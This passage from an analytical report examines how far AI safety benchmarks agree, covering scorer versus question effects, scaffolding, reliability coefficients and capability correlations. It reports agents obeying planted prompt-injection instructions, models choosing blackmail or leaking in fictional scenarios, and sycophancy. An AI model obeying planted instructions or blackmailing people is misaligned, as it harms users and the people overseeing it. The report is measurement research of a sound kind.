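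Models that score the same on AgentDojo can score very differently on another benchmark. If Li and colleagues' column is reversed, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both resisted every AgentDojo attack in their study. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that, in what appear to be legal-work tasks, planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 58% to 59% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% to 12.5%, depending on the agent software.

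A model can pass one safety check and fail another on the same results. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model tested. Yet attackers got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. It would pass a check that allows up to 1% of attempts to succeed, but fail one that allows no successful attempts.

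### Choosing a model by one score

As with the chat benchmarks, weak agreement doesn't make any of these tests invalid, because their makers never claimed that they all measured the same thing. For example, an agent can refuse to commit fraud for its user and still be easy for a stranger to trick.

The disagreement matters when a buyer treats one score as a measure of an agent's general safety. Of the 18 models, a buyer who looked only at AgentHarm would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which obeyed the planted instructions in 68% of its usable InjecAgent answers. A buyer who looked only at InjecAgent would choose GPT-4.1-nano, which met an average of 58% of the criteria for completing AgentHarm's harmful tasks. A buyer who looked only at R-Judge's harmless records would choose o3-mini, which happened to do well on all three.

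A company whose agent will read email from strangers should give most weight to tests of whether the agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads. These tests should cover every place where the agent will encounter outside text. A company that offers an agent to the public also needs to know whether the agent will carry out harmful tasks for its users. A good score on planted-instruction tests does little to predict this.

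## Experiments that separate the test questions from the scoring

Two safety benchmarks usually differ in both their questions and their scoring, so the correlation between their results can't show which difference causes them to disagree. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to separate the effect of answer format from the effect of what each test was meant to measure.

A crossed design avoids the problem. Researchers collect a model's answers to every set of questions, then run every scorer on those same answers. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has an unsafe rate of 60% on benchmark A and 20% on benchmark B. The full results might look like either row of this table:

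| Cause of the gap | A's questions, A's scorer | A's questions, B's scorer | B's questions, A's scorer | B's questions, B's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly scoring | 60% | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Mostly questions | 60% | 55% | 25% | 20% |

The published scores, 60% and 20%, are the same in both rows. Only the two middle columns show why the scores differ, and getting those numbers requires running the crossed experiment.

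If the gap comes mostly from scoring, B's testers can estimate Heron's result under their own rules by rescoring A's saved answers. If it comes mostly from the questions, those answers help little, and B's testers need to ask Heron their own questions.

### Five question sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran a crossed experiment of this kind in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They chose five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. The benchmarks' scorers have quite different standards despite this shared source.

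| Benchmark | AI model that scores the answers | What counts against the model | Average result on its own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 57% unsafe |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Degree of compliance that violates a policy | 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 20% unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific, convincing answer | 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
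| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 97% unsafe |

All 13 models were free to download. Four were ordinary chat models, three were versions with the tendency to refuse removed, and six were popular fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each question once, and all five scorers graded every answer, giving 25 combinations of question set and scorer.

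Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the questions did. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers when the questions were fixed, compared with 9.9 points across question sets when the scorer was fixed.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, which seems right. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin tossed 13 times would land heads at least 8 times in about 29% of trials. Their statistical test, which also accounts for the size of the differences, gives a p-value of 0.05. The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured this result, because the question sets came from similar policies while the scorers ranged from very strict to very lenient. Benchmarks that also differed in language or conversation length might show a larger effect of the questions.

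### One set of answers, opposite verdicts

The ForbiddenQuestions results show how much a scorer can matter. These are the average unsafe rates for the same answers to the same questions, with two invented limits:

| Scorer | Unsafe rate | Limit of 50% | Limit of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% | Fail | Fail |
| StrongREJECT | About 45% | Pass | Fail |
| HarmEval | About 35% | Pass | Fail |
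| HEx-PHI | About 29% | Pass | Pass |
| JailbreakBench | About 12% | Pass | Pass |

At any limit between 12% and 97%, a model with these average results would pass under JailbreakBench's scorer and fail under ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, even though the answers are the same.

ForbiddenQuestions' scorer is an extreme case because it marks almost any reply that resembles an answer as unsafe. It also gave very high rates on the other question sets, so it barely distinguishes one model from another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore left it out of comparisons that required telling models apart. The median of 15.5 points almost certainly excludes it too, since the five rates in the table alone have a standard deviation of about 29 points.

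The other four scorers would still disagree if their software were better, because the makers of the benchmarks disagree about what "unsafe" means. For example, a model asked how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information might explain the general idea without giving instructions. Some scorers penalise that explanation, while others penalise only usable detail. Similarly, a model may decline a question about race or politics and explain why, and a scorer that looks for any ethical concern may flag the explanation.

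JailbreakBench's strict scorer was the most consistent of the four, varying by 5.6 points on average across question sets, compared with 14.2 for StrongREJECT's. But a consistent scorer isn't necessarily accurate, since one that marked every answer as safe would never vary.

### Changing only the scorer's instructions

Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped whole scorers, so their results don't show whether the scorer's AI model, instructions or cut-off mattered most. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the scorer's instructions. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The last column applies a hypothetical limit of 10% harmful answers.

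| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Instructions under which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |

Some of the instructions differed in structure, for example by telling the scorer to check each claim separately, but most of the variation came from plain rewording. A model's rate could differ by as much as 20.1 points across three versions with the same structure and framing. Zhang had no human grades to compare with, so the experiment can't show which wording is best.

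How much the harmful rate varied across the 12 sets of instructions depended heavily on the type of harm. It varied by 39.6 points for requests for copyrighted text, 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and 3.5 points for cybercrime. The smaller variation is somewhat reassuring for frameworks concerned with weapons, but the average harmful rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5%, so a 4.3-point difference could still decide the result under a strict limit.

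A scorer can also be harder on one model than on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sets out the problem for attack success rates. The measured rate is

measured unsafe rate = (truly unsafe share × proportion caught) + (truly safe share × proportion wrongly flagged)

Suppose that 10% of each of two models' answers are truly unsafe, and the scorer catches 90% of those for both. If the scorer also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe answers, that model's measured unsafe rate is 10.8%. If it wrongly flags 12% of the second model's safe answers, perhaps because that model refuses politely and at length, the second model's measured rate is 19.8%. With a limit of 15%, the first model passes and the second fails, though they are equally safe. OpenAI's staff suspected an error of this kind when their scorer missed some of Claude's indirect refusals.

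### Which rankings and harms hold up

A scorer that is simply harsher than another gives every model a higher unsafe rate but may still rank the models in the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore also compared rankings, leaving out ForbiddenQuestions' scorer.

The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. Google's Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two of the three models whose refusals had been removed stayed among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, and one finance model's rank varied by nine places. Zhang found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets of instructions, while several models in the middle swapped places.

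For privacy, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.29, compared with the 0.84 reported earlier for fraud. If half of all models passed each test, a model that passed one benchmark's fraud test would have just over an 80% chance of passing another's. For privacy, the chance would be about 60%, not much better than the 50% for unrelated tests.

Much of the agreement between benchmarks on fraud may come from models' general willingness to comply with harmful requests. Within a single benchmark, models' rankings on fraud and on other harms had an average correlation of 0.81, almost as high as the 0.84 for fraud across benchmarks. The three models with their refusals removed probably add to the agreement, because they would tend to do badly on every kind of harm. For privacy, the correlation with other harms in the same benchmark was 0.69, far above the 0.29 between benchmarks,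 so a model's privacy ranking depended more on which benchmark tested it than on how it handled privacy.

### The same questions in two formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined a different part of the test, how testers put a question to the model. In the October 2026 version, the main experiment covers 60,112 graded responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. In a smaller experiment, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words.

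| Test | Multiple choice | Own words | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (not simply agreeing with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Measured safety rose by about 5 to 20 points when the answer options were removed. General knowledge scores fell, so the open-ended format didn't make every test easier.

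This experiment was not fully crossed, because the scoring changed along with the format. Software picked out the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while an AI model graded the open answers, so some of the change could come from a lenient grader. Whatever the cause, results from two frameworks that used the same questions in these two ways could still differ by the same amount.

The format also changed which model did best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice with 57.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 42.1%. In open answers, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-5.2 would pass in both formats, while Opus and Mistral Large 2 would pass only with open answers.

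### Splitting a task among agents

Gringras's main experiment tested whether a safety score measured on a model alone still holds when the model runs in a scaffold, which is software that directs it through several steps, as in many AI agents. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each scaffold lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points.

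A third scaffold, map-reduce, breaks a question into smaller ones, answers them in separate calls to the model, and combines the results. It had a much larger effect, lowering the average score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, but the effect on individual models varied widely.

| Model | Overall score, alone | Overall change with map-reduce, in points | Sycophancy score, alone | Sycophancy score with map-reduce |
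|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | No data | No data |

The average sycophancy score rose by only 0.4 points, although Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The two models are 38 points apart on sycophancy when run alone, but only 2.4 points apart with map-reduce. Someone who knew only the average effect and a model's original score could badly misjudge how the model would behave inside this scaffold.

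Part of the overall decline comes from map-reduce damaging the test questions. When it split a multiple-choice question into parts, the model calls that handled the parts rarely received the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus answered 189 of these safely on its own, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered about two-thirds of their losses, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered none.

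The scoring method also changed the results here. A keyword-matching rule flagged 160 of 407 intermediate steps as leaking information, while an AI model grading the same steps flagged 18.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. Without Opus 4.6, the average effect of map-reduce falls to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

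### How reliable a combined score is

A buyer might hope that averaging several benchmarks and set-ups would cancel out these differences. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for exams, offers a way to check. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, describe it as separating signal from noise. Here the signal is the variation among models that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds, and the noise is the variation that comes from the particular ones chosen. The coefficient is

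G = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

G ranges from 0 to 1. It is also roughly the correlation we would expect between the original combined scores and those of a second team that repeated the exercise with different benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind.

Gringras estimated G at 0.251 for an average over four benchmarks and four set-ups. The estimated signal has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, which implies noise of about 4.5 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, a model that is truly 2.6 points safer than another would still get the lower average about a third of the time.

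The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. The next table shows what this range would mean if half of all models passed each of two combined tests.

| G | Chance that a model that passes one also passes the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.251 | 58% |
| 0.879 | 84% |

The interval ranges from a pass on one combined test giving no information about the other to it being a good predictor. It is this wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro because it had no valid sycophancy results. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark instead raises the estimate to 0.58, and a method that can handle missing results gives 0.37. The intervals for both estimates also start at zero.

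In the February 2026 version, Gringras reported a G of 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and wrote that safety rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks. Even a true G of zero would mean that the rankings were unrelated, not reversed. Gringras later removed 2,696 faulty records, about 4% of the total, including 2,000 from the wrong Gemini model. In the October version, Gringras no longer claims that reliability is zero, but some papers, including Khan and Hadfield-Menell's, still cite the older result.

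G also applies only to rankings. For a fixed pass mark, differences in benchmark difficulty matter too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains that this calls for a separate "dependability" coefficient, which counts those differences as noise. It can't be higher than G, and in Gringras's data it would probably be much lower, because models on their own averaged 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy.

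Adding more questions of the same kind may not make model rankings much more reliable. Hardy and colleagues studied 22 benchmarks of what agents can do and found that the reliability of the rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10, because each benchmark used only a few scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures come from capability tests and may not apply to safety, but the reasoning does. If models' safety rankings change from one benchmark to the next, a framework gains more from adding different benchmarks than from lengthening the ones it has.

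### When a pass is likely to carry over

A model is most likely to pass a second framework if it passed the first by a wide margin. On Khan and Hadfield-Menell's figures, changing both the questions and the scorer would typically move an unsafe rate by about 18 points, if the two effects are independent (√(15.5² + 9.9²) ≈ 18). If two frameworks both set a limit of 40%, a model with an unsafe rate of 5% under one would probably pass the other, but a model at 35% could easily fail.

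Passing one framework's checks is also more likely to predict passing another's when both require the same kind of evidence to count an answer as unsafe, and less likely when one uses multiple-choice questions and the other uses open-ended ones. Testing a model on its own gives weak evidence of how it will behave when a scaffold breaks up the task, though the two simpler scaffolds changed most models' overall scores by less than four points.

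Framework developers could remove some of this uncertainty with little extra work by sharing models' answers as well as their scores. Another framework's developers could then run their own scorer on those answers to measure how much of any disagreement came from scoring. Where the answers contain dangerous details, a government institute could rescore them in private.

### Tests of catastrophic risks

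Neither of the two main experiments covered evaluations of catastrophic risk. Khan and Hadfield-Menell name cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas for later work, and Gringras tested only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. Applying their percentages to a test of whether a model can help build a weapon would be a guess.

There is some evidence that format matters for such tests too. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models almost never refused, even on questions they often refused when no answer options were given. They were also about as accurate on those questions as on the others. A multiple-choice score of this kind therefore measures what a model knows, but gives little indication of whether it would refuse to tell a user.

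A test's format can also hide an increase in ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of a virology test. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked for the single correct option. SecureBio later asked for every correct option, which is harder, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so format may not explain the whole change.

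A difference like this could determine whether a developer may skip outside evaluation under the European Union's Code of Practice, since one condition is that the new model scores no higher than an older reference model. With o1 as the reference, o3 would have met that condition on the single-answer version but not on the version with several correct answers.

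## General capability as a source of agreement

Two safety tests can agree about a set of models just because both depend on the models' general capability. Giving accurate medical advice and spotting a forged invoice have little to do with each other, but a model with good reading comprehension and broad knowledge will do well at both. This kind of agreement is desirable when a framework checks whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, but when it checks whether a model behaves well, the agreement may have nothing to do with behaviour.

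### How closely capability tests agree

The research group Epoch AI compared benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so scores on a mathematics test predict scores on a coding test almost as well as they predict scores on another mathematics test. Epoch's site still gave these figures in early December 2026, although the group had begun tracking 22 more benchmarks by July, some of them on cybersecurity (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models.

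Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median correlation between the index and a benchmark is 0.90. If two benchmarks with that correlation had only general capability in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90). Epoch observed 0.73, so general capability could account for all of the typical agreement. However, the 0.90 is somewhat inflated because Epoch calculates the index from the same benchmarks.

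The 0.73 may also overstate how well the benchmarks agree. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and some benchmarks cover many years of releases. For example, METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Safety frameworks mostly have to judge the newest models, which are much closer in capability.

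### Safety tests that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how many safety benchmarks actually measure capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics and put every benchmark on the same scale. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. It captured 70.8% of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

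The last step was to correlate the capability score with each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer.

| Safety test | What a high score is meant to show | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
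| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, where the text gives the answer | Avoiding bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making decisions without discrimination | 0.33 |
| BBQ, where the text doesn't give the answer | Avoiding bias | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
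| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. By that standard, the first five tests in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They recommend that the makers of every new safety test report its correlation with capability and try to keep that correlation low. They also want developers to stop presenting higher scores on tests that track capability as gains in safety.

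Sometimes a safety measure tracks general capability because of the formula used to calculate it. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration for which lower is better, is the sum of two parts, one for poor calibration and one that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model always says it is 80% sure and is right 90% of the time, and another always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24 and the first model's is 0.10, because the first gets more answers right. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. Using only the calibration part cut the correlation to 0.20.

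### Whether newer models are simply better trained

A correlation with capability does not prove that a test measures capability. Newer models are more capable, but their developers have also had more time to learn methods for making them honest and careful. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If those methods have improved as steadily, even a good test of honesty would correlate with capability.

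The 2024 study itself contains some evidence against this explanation. Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis on base models, which are models before the training that turns them into chat assistants. TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 0.70 and MT-Bench at 0.64. Careful training in good behaviour can't explain much of this, because most of that training comes later. However, developers may also have become better at choosing the text that base models learn from.

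The 2026 studies use other methods to check whether release date explains the agreement. Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 and found broadly the same patterns in the older and newer halves. Scores on tests labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests of the same label, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers capability and economic benchmarks, adjusted every score for release date. This reduced the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. Release date therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but most of it remains after the adjustment.

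Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer. If each developer's models became more capable and better behaved together, capability and good behaviour should correlate within a developer. Among six developers with at least four models each, the correlations differed in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. These results show little trend, but with so few models per developer they are weak evidence that there is none. They do suggest that newer models' better training doesn't raise every behaviour score, so better training is a doubtful explanation for why some scores track capability so closely.

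A cleaner test would use models of several sizes that one developer trained at the same time and in the same way. Release date could not then explain any correlation between capability and safety scores.

### Removing capability from a correlation

Partial correlation measures how much two tests still agree after controlling for capability. Suppose four weak models average 50 on both tests and four strong models average 80.

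| Model | General capability | Score on A | Score on B | A minus group average | B minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | 40 | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | Weak | 40 | 60 | −10 | +10 |
| 3 | Weak | 60 | 40 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | Weak | 60 | 60 | +10 | +10 |
| 5 | Strong | 70 | 70 | −10 | −10 |
| 6 | Strong | 70 | 90 | −10 | +10 |
| 7 | Strong | 90 | 70 | +10 | −10 |
| 8 | Strong | 90 | 90 | +10 | +10 |

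The scores on A and B have an ordinary correlation of 0.69, but the correlation between the last two columns is zero. A model that scores above its group's average on A is no more likely to score above its group's average on B.

With a pass mark of 80 on both tests, models 7 and 8 pass A, and one of those two passes B. Only 25% of all eight models pass B, so passing A seems to double the chance of passing B to 50%. But among the four strong models, half pass B whether or not they passed A, so A's result doesn't help a buyer predict which of those four will pass B.

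Real models don't fall into two neat groups, so researchers predict each test score from capability with a fitted line and correlate the errors. The result is

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

where r_AB is the correlation between the two tests, and r_AC and r_BC are their correlations with capability. If both tests correlate with capability at 0.8 and with each other at 0.64, the partial correlation is zero. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, it is 0.44. Removing capability can also reveal agreement. Suppose A rises with capability (0.6), B falls with it (−0.6), and A and B look unrelated. Their partial correlation is then 0.56.

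Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test was a partial correlation of this kind, calculated on ranks, so general knowledge does not explain it. But they measured capability with two knowledge tests, so some other ability, such as planning, could still explain part of it. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their correlations, but they suggest doing so by subtracting the part of each benchmark's results that the first principal component predicts.

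### Tests of dangerous ability

A test of dangerous ability should track general capability, because a model that understands more chemistry, writes better code and makes fewer mistakes over a long task will usually be more useful to an attacker.

The most direct figures come from WMDP, the last test in Ren and colleagues' list, which asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models get a higher safety score for answering more questions wrong. Hazardous knowledge, which is the safety score with its sign reversed, correlated with general capability at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. If general capability were the only link between the subjects, biology and cybersecurity scores would correlate at about 0.75. At that correlation, if half of all models stayed below the limit on each test, a model that stayed below it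 on biology would have about a 77% chance of staying below it on cybersecurity.

That figure applies to a set of models ranging from tiny to large. If the leading models vary only a third as much in general capability as the full set, then on the usual straight-line assumptions the correlations of 0.88 and 0.86 would fall to about 0.5, the correlation between the two subjects to about 0.25, and the 77% to 58%. General capability predicts very well that a small old model will stay below everyone's thresholds, but it helps much less with two leading models released in the same month.

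#### Biology

Scores on biology tests have risen together. SecureBio publishes a dashboard covering more than a dozen measures and nine companies over more than three years. In a talk about the dashboard, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai says that scores are rising on every test it tracks. But two tests whose scores have both risen for three years can still rank current models differently. GPT-6 Astra set a record on one of SecureBio's tests and did worse than its predecessor on another.

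Some of the rise may reflect programming skill rather than knowledge of biology. ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, requires programming in every task, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models beat human experts most consistently at coding. The experts were most competitive on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, which called for biological creativity. If a framework relied on the code-heavy tasks, models could cross its threshold mainly by becoming better programmers.

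Companies' biology results may also agree because the companies use the same tests, in which case the agreement shows only that the tests are repeatable. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common of these sets were publicly described, including SecureBio's virology test.

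#### Cyberattack

An AI model can be better at one part of a cyberattack than another. The attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that today's cyber abilities follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump.

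The best models had nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch had for finding flaws, so Epoch relied on reports from the field. Mythos Preview's users reported far more flaws after its release, but they were also spending far more to find them. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So the advance in April 2026 might have been a leap under a framework whose cyber threshold depends on building exploits, but a modest step under one whose threshold depends on finding flaws.

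*ExploitBench* (2026) splits the process further, into 16 separately scored achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The paper argues that causing a crash and gaining control of memory need different skills, as they do in human experts. That is a reason to score them separately, but we can only learn from the scores how closely they correlate in AI models.

The link between cyber ability and general capability may also be weak at the bottom of the scale. In cyber tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models showed no measurable risk until they reached a minimum level of capability. Beyond that level, safety scores fell as capability rose, with one notable exception. A pass by a less capable model therefore shows only that it was too weak to make progress on the tests.

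#### Autonomy

There is less evidence on autonomy. Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks that required an agent to use tools over many turns. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports high correlations for METR's time-horizon measure, but attributes them partly to wide gaps between release dates.

Some evidence points to an ability that is partly separate from general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* broke benchmark scores into components, the first of which captured about half of all the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at computer-based agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes. Two companies' models could therefore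 have the same overall capability but differ in what they can do unsupervised.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Which explanation is right affects how long agreement between frameworks will last. If it is the second, a developer could leave virology out of training and produce a model that is strong in general but weak in biology. Two good biology tests would still agree about that model, but its general capability would no longer predict either result.

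This suggests that different frameworks' thresholds for the same danger will often be crossed within months of each other if they are set at similar levels. The matching biology verdicts of 2025 fit that pattern, though shared tests and shared uncertainty could also explain them.

### Tests of behaviour

Agreement between behaviour tests is harder to interpret. If two companies' tests of truthfulness both track capability as TruthfulQA does, a strong model will pass both. A buyer will then learn that the model is capable, which they probably knew already, but very little about whether it would mislead someone when it has an incentive to.

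Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing tests of moral knowledge from tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise right and wrong, but they behaved worse in the adventure games and flattered the user more. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring each test. The chat models in their study are now old.

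Newer results also vary. In Wang and colleagues' main set of 21 models, more capable models tended to behave worse in the blackmail and leak scenarios (a correlation of −0.44) but perform better on customer-service tasks. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. When the researchers expanded the set to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the 19 added models it was +0.07. These results are therefore weak evidence that more capable models behave either worse or better.

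In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, more capable models were generally safer on long computer-use tasks, probably in part because they followed instructions better. They were still not reliably safe, and the comparison excludes tasks that the models failed to carry out. AgentHarm counts such failures as safe. Two tests that scored failures this way would both rate weak models as safe, but this agreement would disappear as the models improved.

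Greater ability can also make the same tendency more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. GPT-5 uses the same skill to teach chemistry and to produce such material.

A model's developer appears to matter more than its capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail scenarios and over half on jailbreaks. Models with similar knowledge scores had quite different safety scores.

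### Which kind of pass should carry over best

A finding that a model is below a capability threshold should therefore predict the same finding under another framework better than findings about safeguards or behaviour do. General capability strongly affects results on any two tests of the same dangerous ability, and it is close to what both frameworks are meant to measure. Behaviour tests have no equally strong common cause that is itself about behaviour. Safeguard results may agree partly because reviewers under both frameworks examine the same filter, but they also depend on how hard each team of attackers tries and who can get access to the model.

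The idea that general capability makes frameworks' results agree is inferred from correlations among individual tests, and it could be wrong for the models that matter most, those near a threshold. The leading models there are close together in general capability, so it explains less of the difference between their results. A model's cyber result may then depend on whether a framework tests its ability to find flaws or to build exploits.

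Testing the inference would require results from at least two frameworks' capability, safeguard and behaviour checks on the same models, from several developers. For each kind of check, researchers could then measure how much more likely models that passed the first framework's check were to pass the second's than models overall, and repeat the comparison among models of similar general capability. If the true correlations were about 0.75 for capability checks and 0.3 for behaviour checks, roughly 40 models would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The inference would fail if, among models of similar capability, safeguard or behaviour passes predicted passing the second framework's checks as well as capability passes did.

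## How much assurance a second pass adds

If passing one framework's check guaranteed passing another's, a buyer would learn nothing new from the second pass. Two checks can agree because both detect danger well or because both miss the same dangers, and a record of matching passes looks much the same either way.

### The argument that overlap creates false confidence

The argument has four steps:

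1. Frameworks overlap, because they look for the same dangers and often use the same tests.
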